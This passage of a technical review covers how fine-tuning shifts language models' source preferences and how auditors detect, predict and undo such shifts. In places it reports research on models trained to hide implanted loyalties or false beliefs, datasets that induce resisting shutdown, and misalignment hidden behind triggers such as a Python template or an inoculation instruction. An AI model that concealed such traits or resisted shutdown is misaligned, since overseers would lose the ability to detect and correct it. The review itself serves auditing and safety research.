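$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

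independent comparisons, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 comparisons per model. A gap of 10 points needs only about 385, and a gap of 20 points about 90.

A preference like the one for Kelto, which moved choices by 20 to 25 points, would therefore be easy to find. Side effects are usually smaller. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, they averaged about a quarter of the change in the trained trait. At that ratio, a 20-point shift would produce a side effect of about 5 points.

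The comparisons must also be independent. A source swap test presents the same two hotels four times, so the four answers should be averaged and counted as one comparison. Asking a model one question 1,560 times would measure its answer to that question precisely but reveal nothing about its answers to other questions. An auditor can use fewer comparisons by giving both models the same ones and analysing only those where their choices differ. If 10% of choices move towards site A and 5% move away from it, the gap is still 5 points, but about 470 comparisons in total are enough to detect it.

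Testing many subjects further increases the number of comparisons each one needs. With ten subjects and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% by ten keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but each subject then needs about 2,650 comparisons per model instead of 1,560.

### Asking the model

A model's stated source preferences are often a poor guide to its behaviour, although asking for them would be much easier than testing its choices. Khan and colleagues found that how closely stated preferences matched behaviour varied widely across sources and models. Fine-tuning could widen the gap, because training on hotel listings rewards the model for choosing site A but not for describing that habit. Its choices might therefore change while its stated preferences stay the same.

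Some models also deny what they have learned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An automated investigator was best at uncovering the behaviours when its tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under test. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to expose than those trained on demonstrations. A source preference learned from example choices resembles the harder case, although an ordinary developer would have no reason to train the model to deny it.

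### Side effects nobody expected

An auditor finds spread only in the subjects that the tests cover, and people are poor at guessing which subjects to test. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that mostly resembled ordinary training data. Training on each one raised the rate of at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

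The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked them to pick which of eight behaviours each one would cause. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing would have given 50%, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, scored 86%, but much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. If only the behaviour that the search had targeted counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

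The search favoured datasets with unpredictable effects, so ordinary data may have fewer unexpected effects. An auditor should still ask a strong model to suggest subjects to test, and should keep looking after finding one side effect. Putting a few training examples in the prompt can also suggest subjects, but this sometimes shifts answers in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, the classical music examples moved political answers slightly to the left when placed in the prompt and slightly to the right when used for fine-tuning.

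Ye and colleagues also found that retraining on some datasets did not reproduce the original side effect. Thousands of answers from one fine-tuned model are enough to measure that model's behavior well, but another model trained on the same data may behave differently, so a careful audit would repeat the training several times.

### Context or training?

An assistant can start citing different sources without being retrained, because it has stored a memory about the user. To isolate this effect, Hagar, in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, had six models answer five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar varied only a short memory about the user, such as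 that the user was a Republican, distrusted the mainstream media or liked a certain publisher.

Every answer with a memory had a counterpart without one, from the same model and with the same question and article order. Some trials used a memory about a houseplant as a placebo. It had no detectable effect, so the effects of the other memories came from their content.

A memory naming a publisher that the user liked raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the publisher was right-leaning, the rate rose from 8% to 58% in GPT-6 Luna. That is about twice the shift that 5,000 training pairs produced in Song and colleagues' models, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. An auditor who compared a fine-tuned assistant that had such a memory with an original that had none could easily mistake the memory's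 effect for an effect of the training.

Hagar did not vary the training, but the design extends to it naturally. An auditor would test the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the memory, on the same articles. Suppose they cited an outlet at these rates:

| Model | No memory | Memory naming the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned | 45% | 70% |

Training alone adds 15 points and the memory alone adds 35. Together they add 40 rather than 50, so the memory adds only 25 points to the fine-tuned model. The training may have made the model less responsive to users' tastes, or the outlet may have had less room to rise.

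An auditor should record both whether an outlet appears in an answer and where, because fine-tuning could change how many sources a model cites. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles per answer and the GPT models about three. A preferred publisher therefore mostly moved up the list in Claude's answers, but was often added to GPT's.

### Reading the training from activations

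A behavioural audit requires auditors to list the changes they suspect. Model diffing, which compares activations and revealed the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, can work without such a list. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used it to work out what a model had been trained on from activation differences on unrelated text. Their method has five steps.

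1. They ran 10,000 general texts through the original and the fine-tuned model, and recorded the activations of the middle layer on the first five tokens of each text.
2. For each position *j*, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all *N* texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\big).$$

3. They translated these averages into words. With a technique called Patchscope, they inserted a scaled difference into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, and noted which tokens the model predicted instead. Depending on the kind of training and the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject.
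4. They steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests, as strongly as they could without making it incoherent. A model trained on risky financial advice, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, recommended high-growth stocks.
5. They gave the tokens and the steered answers to an automated investigator based on GPT-5. It could send five prompts to both models before describing what the training had been about.

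Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of at least 2 roughly means that the investigator recognised the broad subject or aim of the training. The investigator reached this grade for 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an investigator that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover. The first investigator received a grade of 4 or more for 30% of the models, and the chat-only investigator for only 1%.

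The researchers warn that narrow training makes the traces unrealistically clear. If every training text concerns cake, a model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. When they replaced this component of the activations with the original model's, predictions became worse on the training texts and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. This pattern is consistent with overfitting. When they added one generic text for every training text, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The method would therefore probably miss a source preference picked up during a large and varied training run.

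None of the 33 models had learned a source preference, and even a clear trace of such a preference might reveal only the subject of the training. Each shop name appeared equally often in Song and colleagues' balanced and aligned datasets, so "Kelto" might appear in the trace after training on either one. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the balanced control, instead of with the original model, should remove much of what the two kinds of training have in common, but nobody appears to have tried this.

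Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that works better when the training texts are diluted with generic ones. It needs only logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and no activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 general texts, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning increased most, and then find which tokens appear on the most lists. This produced more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every level of dilution, up to two generic texts for each training text.

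They also tried it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (the models that score answers during training) and then to hide those beliefs. The top tokens included signs of at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, pointed to the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against a list of the beliefs. Someone who saw only "aluminum" and "calcium" would be unlikely to guess that the belief was about quoting atomic numbers.

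The choice of texts also mattered. Words for colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which fits a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. By analogy, a preference between two medical journals might not show up with general web text.

### Measuring a suspected trait

Once an auditor suspects a particular change, a persona vector allows a more direct measurement. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, set out to build one for each of 53 traits in two models. They had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions not to show it, and subtracted the average activations:

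$$v_t = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-}h(x).$$

Here $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the answers with and without trait *t*, and $h(x)$ is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of answer *x*. An auditor can then check whether fine-tuning moved the activations further along $v_t$.

This check assumes that the direction keeps its meaning through training, and some evidence supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from a model early in its pretraining could still steer the finished version, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

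A persona vector can also flag training data before anyone trains on it. For each prompt $x_i$ in the dataset, the developer takes the training answer $y_i$ and the answer $\hat y_i$ that the untrained model gives by itself, and computes how much further the training answers lie along the vector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

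If the training answers average 1.8 along the vector and the model's own answers average 1.1, the difference of 0.7 suggests that training could strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own average corrects for prompts that bring out the trait in almost any answer. Averaging over thousands of examples could also expose a slant too weak to notice in any single example, like the slants Aden-Ali and colleagues describe.

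The method depends on getting the model to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues could not build the "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b in the usual way because the model refused to write "evil" answers. However, a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked in the original model.

For source preferences, the trait might be deferring to official sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found an activation direction for a similar trait. In their tests, a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their correct answers. In three open models, they computed the direction in which such a note shifted the activations, then removed it. Agreement with the false source fell by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the matching direction, computed from a user's claim to be an expert, reduced that agreement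 by at most 11 points.

Deference to sources and deference to users are therefore at least partly separate, although removing the source direction in OLMo-3.1, one of the three models, also cut agreement with users by 37 points. If an auditor finds no change in sycophancy, the model's treatment of sources may still have changed.

Kumar and Chopra did no fine-tuning, so using their direction to compare a model before and after fine-tuning goes beyond what they tested. It might also fail in some models. In Gemma-4, the direction indicated whether the prompt contained an endorsement but had no reliable effect on whether the model followed it.

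### Predicting the effects of training

Screening with a persona vector requires choosing a trait first. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead averaged a model's activations over the whole dataset. Before fine-tuning the model, they added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers to predict how it would behave after fine-tuning. Their datasets were meant to create a preference for something the examples never mentioned. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

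| Intended preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecast had the right direction in three of the four cases, but it greatly underestimated the effect on Reagan. In the fourth case, it predicted a rise for New York City, which instead almost disappeared from the answers. New York City also disappeared after training on ordinary data, so the slant in the dataset was probably not the cause. The researchers tried a range of multipliers and reported the best result, but a developer who did not yet know the outcome would not know which multiplier to choose. Still, searching the data for keywords and having GPT-4o read it detected nothing, and the forecasts took only about 18% to 27% of the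 computing time of fine-tuning this model.

To forecast spread, a developer needs to know which *other* judgements a trained preference will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four base models towards 49 of the values, one at a time, using either DPO or SFT. They then measured all 66 values in scenarios where two values recommended different actions. If *a* is the original model's average score for following value $v_2$, and *a′* its score after training on value $v_1$, the spread from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

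$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so *G* is 0.25. If it instead falls to 0.45, it loses a quarter of its original value, so *G* is −0.25.

To forecast the spread, the researchers represented each value by a vector, such as a persona vector, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. More similar values should promote each other more. The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual spread, compared with 0.05 for methods that compared written descriptions of the values. No method based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may promote a second more than training on the second promotes the first.

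The poor result for written descriptions gives auditors reason to be wary of choosing test subjects because they sound related to the training. A correlation of 0.45 is much better but explains only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A useful forecast should also beat one that ignores which trait the training targets. A forecast that ignored the trait reached 0.58 in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, though these used other traits and another measure.

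None of the 66 values was trust in a particular source, so applying the method to source preferences is an extrapolation. A developer could build one vector for trusting booking site A and others for trusting certain newspapers, doubting experts or favouring lower taxes, then start by testing the traits whose vectors are closest to the booking site's. Some of this work might carry over between models, since the similarities among Liu and colleagues' persona vectors correlated at 0.84 on average between trained models. Because the forecasts are so rough, the developer should also use part of the audit to test subjects chosen at random.

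## How can the shift be prevented or reversed?

A developer who still has the original weights can undo a shifted source preference by restoring them, or by removing the LoRA adapter that holds the change. This also discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, such as how to match hotels to requests. Other methods are meant to remove the shift but keep the useful learning. Some change the training data, the training objective or the model's activations during training. Others are applied afterward, through further training or a change to the model's input when people use it. Researchers have tried only some of these methods on source preferences. The rest come from work on harmful, biased or politically slanted models, so it is an inference that they would also work on source preferences.

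### Balancing the sources

Song and colleagues first created preferences for invented shops, then used the same kind of training to change a preference that models already had. Their three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress somewhat more than half the time when the products were equally good. DPO on 5,000 pairs could remove, strengthen or reverse this preference, depending on how often Amazon's name appeared on the better product.

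| Amazon's name on the better product | Amazon chosen when products were equally good |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 17.7–25.3% |

Trying to cancel a bias by showing the model pairs in which the favoured source loses can overcorrect it. In the last row, those pairs replaced a mild preference for Amazon with a much stronger one for its rivals.

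The 50% in the second row may also overstate how much of the model's tilt towards Amazon was removed. DPO's loss measures only changes from the starting model. If Amazon's name carries no information about which product is better, a perfect fit to the data would leave the original tilt unchanged. The rate can still fall to 50% if training makes the model respond more strongly to the product descriptions. Suppose Amazon's name adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a product. The name then changes the choice only when everything else favours the other product by less than 0.3. If training triples the typical gap between descriptions, the name will change only about a third as many choices, even though it still adds 0.3.

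Song and colleagues counted which selection was more likely, but that count can't show whether the tilt was removed or only outweighed. Measuring how far the log-odds move when the labels are swapped would show which happened. The difference matters in practice because an outweighed tilt could return whenever two descriptions are nearly identical.

### Diluting the data

Balancing works only for a feature the developer has thought of. Data mixing, which adds generic examples to the narrow ones, doesn't require the developer to identify the feature. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models on the 200 economics questions and answers plus 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks.

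Dilution undid more of the right-leaning model's shift than the left-leaning model's. Across ten subjects outside economics, the left-leaning model's average shift fell from +0.20 to +0.10, but the shift remained significant in all ten. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to −0.02, and only its answers on the environment and on science still differed significantly from the original model's. Graham and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so dilution undid more of the training that opposed this lean. If source preferences behave the same way, dilution would weaken a new preference for a tabloid more than one for a medical journal, which models already tend to trust.

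The share of good data needed to prevent misalignment depends on the type of bad data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad answers. Some misalignment appeared once incorrect health advice made up 25% of the set, or insecure code made up 75%. But the "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% bad answers, when the model still passed every behavioural test.

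Such tests miss some damage that shows up when the questions resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting, 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

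Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions, but 22.3% of the time when given a system prompt with instructions to write its answer inside a Python template.

Generic examples could partly help a developer who wants a hotel assistant to favour site A and nothing more, if they confined the effect to hotel searches. But the models that had learned to write bad code also gave misaligned answers about other things when prompted with the template. By analogy, an assistant might give its usual opinion of a newspaper in ordinary conversation but a different one when the question is formatted like a hotel listing.

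Training on less data or for less time is another option. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early let models learn a narrow task before they became misaligned on unrelated questions. This works only if the model learns the wanted skill before the unwanted preference. In Song and colleagues' invented-shop data, the shop's name was an easy clue to the better product, so a model might well learn to rely on the name before it learned to judge the descriptions.

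### Giving the bias its own parameter

Ordinary DPO treats every label as evidence of quality. If the people or models who rated the answers favoured a certain source, the only place for that bias to go is into the trained model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give it somewhere else to go. Their bias-adjusted DPO adds one number, θ, for how much a rater favours answers with a particular attribute:

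$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *u* is the quantity inside σ in ordinary DPO, $\theta_k$ is the bias of rater *k*, and δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. The subscripts *w* and *l* again stand for the chosen and the rejected answer. Training adjusts θ along with the model's weights.

The effect is to change how much the model learns from each pair. The weight on a pair is σ(−*u* − θ(δ_w − δ_l)), and *u* is zero at the start. Suppose θ has reached 1 while *u* is still close to zero:

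- If only the chosen answer has the attribute, the weight is about 0.27, because bias already explains part of the choice.
- If both answers have it, or neither does, the weight is 0.50, as in ordinary DPO.
- If only the rejected answer has it, the weight is about 0.73, because the chosen answer won despite the bias.

To test the method on a bias of known size, the researchers added signatures to answers, using first names associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. They simulated 60 raters who preferred some of the names. A small Qwen model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before training, 96% after ordinary DPO, and 55% after the bias-adjusted version. Across two models, and for both gender and race, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift, and a separate model judged the answers as good as before.

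Bias-adjusted DPO removed less of a real bias, human raters' tendency to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO on their ratings lengthened the small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385. Bias-adjusted DPO brought them down to between 335 and 341, removing about half of the increase. Length is a harder case to judge because a longer answer is sometimes better.

Subtracting an amount *c* from every rater's bias towards an attribute, and adding it to the reward for every answer with that attribute, does not change any predicted rating. We therefore can't tell from any number of ratings whether the attribute makes answers better or the raters are all biased towards it. But moving *c* from bias to reward multiplies the trained model's odds of producing the attribute by $e^{c/\beta}$. If β and *c* are both 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7.

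By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, so it would stop training from adding to a preference for Amazon but would leave the existing preference in place. A developer can choose a different target, but cannot work out from the ratings what it should be.

The method seems well suited to sources, though nobody has yet applied it to them. The attribute could be "selects the item from Kelto", which a program can check from the prompt and the answer. In the data where Kelto's name was on the better product 80% of the time, θ could absorb much of the association that the model would otherwise learn.

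The method only works on attributes the developer declares, though. When the researchers declared only one of the two kinds of name, the other bias remained, and the method removed less of the declared one. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. An older correction for length, at its published strength, shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens, but those answers used more formatting than the ones from ordinary DPO. Similarly, a shopping agent trained to disregard shop names might start to rely on the house style of each shop's listings.

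### Teaching a model to ignore repetition

The best test of whether a source-related change can stay narrow comes from Schuster and colleagues, who had found that models side with whichever claim the prompt repeats. They wanted to remove this habit from Gemma-3-4B without disturbing its source preferences. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, with LoRA. The loss has two parts:

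$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(U)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(R)\big)$$

*U* is a prompt with two conflicting tables from named sources, and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. *T* and *S* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The first part trains the student to answer ordinary prompts as the teacher does. The second trains it to answer a prompt with repetition as the teacher would answer the same prompt without the repetition.

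With λ at 0.2, as in the experiment, the second part dominates the loss. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 80%. If the student gives it 75% on the ordinary prompt and 45% when the other table is repeated, the two divergences are 0.007 and 0.258, and the loss is 0.208. Training therefore acts almost entirely on the student's response to repetition. To protect the original preferences, the researchers trained on the first part alone for the final 200 steps.

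The next table shows results for sources absent from the training, in percentage points averaged over seven runs. For the "after" figures, the model was also prompted to consider the sources' credibility.

| Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Preference for government | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against no source | Change due to repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
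| Government against social media user | Preference for government | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Government against social media user | Change due to repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

After the training, repetition had lost nearly four-fifths of its effect, and the model still preferred governments to other sources. But one preference that the training was supposed to preserve fell by more than a quarter, and another more than doubled, perhaps because of the added prompt. These results all come from a single task, with the same tables and the same kind of question.

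The first part of the loss could be useful for much more than repetition. A developer who trains a preference between booking sites could add comparisons of newspapers, or questions about tax, and penalise any departure from the original model's answers to them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep the effects of training on bad medical advice from spreading. Like an audit, the penalty covers only the kinds of question the developer includes.

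### Steering during training

Besides measuring a trait, a persona vector can limit the trait's growth during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Persona Vectors*, and it sounds backwards at first, because they steer the model *towards* the unwanted trait while it trains. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* the trait's vector, the model trains with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

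in place of *h*, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the training answers lie 0.7 further along the vector than the model's own answers. Fine-tuning would ordinarily change the weights to close that gap. If steering already closes it, training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. After training, the developer switches the steering off, and the model ends up roughly where it began on that trait but keeps the other things it learned from the data.

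Chen and colleagues tried this on data that made two small models more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. Steering during training limited these traits and reduced the models' general knowledge less than subtracting the vector after training did. Subtraction has to continue as long as the model is in use, and too much of it makes the answers incoherent. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the "toxic persona" direction from their misaligned models, they had to choose a strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or fewer.

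To use the method on a source preference, a developer would need a vector for favouring site A. It is an open question whether a single vector captures such a preference well enough.

An inoculation prompt applies the same idea through an instruction. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so the model doesn't need to change its character to fit them. Slocum and colleagues similarly told a model to pretend that false claims were true, and the model did not believe the claims once the instruction was removed.

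But the inoculation instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts from Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When trained without the instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time if a question had the same formatting as the training examples. When trained with it, the model almost never did so in most training runs, provided there was no system prompt. When the instruction reappeared, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, the model also gave its name as Hitler when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

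The results depended heavily on the exact prompt. With a different prompt, only very similar instructions still triggered the trait. Training the model on answers it had written itself also helped. Steering with a vector may have an advantage because it gives the model no wording to associate with the trait, but the model could still associate the trait with something else in its training examples.

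### Retraining afterwards

A little more training can reverse much of the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

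The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated examples mainly suppress the spread, while examples from the original subject also undo what the model learned from the original fine-tuning. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

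If this holds for sources, generic examples might stop a hotel assistant's training from affecting its political answers but leave its preference for site A intact. Removing that preference too would require hotel examples in which the site makes no difference.

Later work casts doubt on the quick recovery. In Rao and colleagues' financial-advice experiment, most of the rapid repair disappeared once the safe and risky answers were equally long. They studied one model with 14 billion parameters, and a larger one may recover differently. Still, a developer who repairs a model with long, careful answers should check that it has learned more than to write longer answers.

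Dubiński and colleagues used the Python template to test for misalignment that remained hidden after further training. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat gave misaligned answers only about 0.04% to 0.1% of the time without the template.

After the repair, the template still brought out misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for a model that had never seen the insecure code. Benign chat was much less effective when it was mixed in with the insecure code, and the template then brought out misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the order of training may not be the only reason for the gap.

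A repaired model that treats sites A and B alike in conversation may still favor one of them in the format it was trained on. An auditor should therefore test the model in a format as close to the original as possible. For the hotel assistant, that means using the same system prompt, layout of listings and position for the site's name.

### Changing what the model reads

Some remedies don't change the model's weights. The most obvious is to hide the source from the model. In Song and colleagues' replayed searches, this weakened the agents' preferences but did not eliminate them. Hiding names thoroughly also takes some care. The researchers had to search for "Target", "Medium", "Nature" and "Apple" only with capital letters, because each is also an ordinary word. Users who want to avoid a certain site may object to hiding sources, since the assistant can't see where a listing comes from.

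When a prompt supplies missing facts, the model can still see the source but has less reason to guess those facts from it. Song and colleagues tested this on choices between a product from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop, giving the same acceptable price for both. They compared this with two system prompts, one telling the model that a product's source had nothing to do with its price and the other that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product.

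| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Link denied | Opposite link asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

A prompt denying the link barely changed how often the models chose the preferred shop, and in two models the rate rose slightly. A prompt asserting the opposite link lowered the rate in all five models, but four still chose the preferred shop more than 70% of the time. In Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the price lowered the rate more than either prompt did.

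GPT-5.4-nano's result of 51.7% with the opposite link probably reflects two opposing assumptions about price that cancel out, rather than neutrality. The balance could disappear as soon as the listings state their prices or the shopper cares about something else. The prompt also requires the developer to know which shop the model avoids, and to tell the model something about that shop that may be false.

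Other prompts meant to remove a source preference have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any news outlet had little effect, while an instruction to ignore the outlet worked well in *Brand-as-Memory*. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases the models still preferred the repeated claim from the less credible source. A developer can try a prompt in an afternoon, so it makes sense to test it with a source swap rather than assume it will work.

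### When equal treatment is the wrong target

Most of these remedies count as successful when the model treats two sources alike. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim for two hotels that both meet every requirement, but it can do harm when the sources differ in reliability and the model cannot check the facts.

The two sources from the earlier example, which are right 90% and 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, disagree on 42% of questions. A model that always sides with the better source is right 90% of the time. A model that treats them equally has to guess at random when they disagree, so its accuracy falls to 75%. A repair that made the model treat the sources equally would therefore remove its justified preference for the better source along with any bias.

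Missing information makes this a practical problem for shopping agents too. If Walmart is cheaper on average, its name is useful for guessing a price that the listing leaves out, but not when the listing gives the price. Training on balanced pairs teaches a model to ignore the name, which is right for complete listings but could be wrong for incomplete ones. A better dataset would include both kinds of listing, with the source's name as informative in each as it is in real searches.

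Schuster and colleagues tried to preserve a model's current preferences, which avoids this loss but keeps any errors in those preferences. They note that powerful interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official accounts are. Neither equal preference nor the model's current preferences are a neutral target. A developer could train the model to give each source the weight that Bayes' rule implies from its record of accuracy on each kind of question, but for most pairs of websites no such records exist.

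### When the repair does not carry over

The repair is also narrow fine-tuning, so it may not spread as far as the original shift did. The Amazon experiment does not rule this out, because its test used new requests but kept the prompt and task from training. Song and colleagues do not report testing whether the balanced models also became more even-handed in a live search.

However, fine-tuning on correct health advice did realign a model that insecure code had misaligned, although the model kept some of its tendency to write insecure code. Broad bad behaviour may therefore be easier to remove than a specific habit. A preference for one booking site seems closer to a specific habit, so it may also be harder to remove.

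A repair could also generalize too far. If a model learns from thousands of shopping examples that the source never matters, it might treat a medical journal and a tabloid as equally reliable. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar effect when they disabled the weights behind deference to users and the models became less responsive to experts as well. A developer who corrects a preference between Amazon and eBay should therefore also test whether the preference shrinks for shops left out of the repair data, and whether the model still favors the better source on questions where source quality matters.
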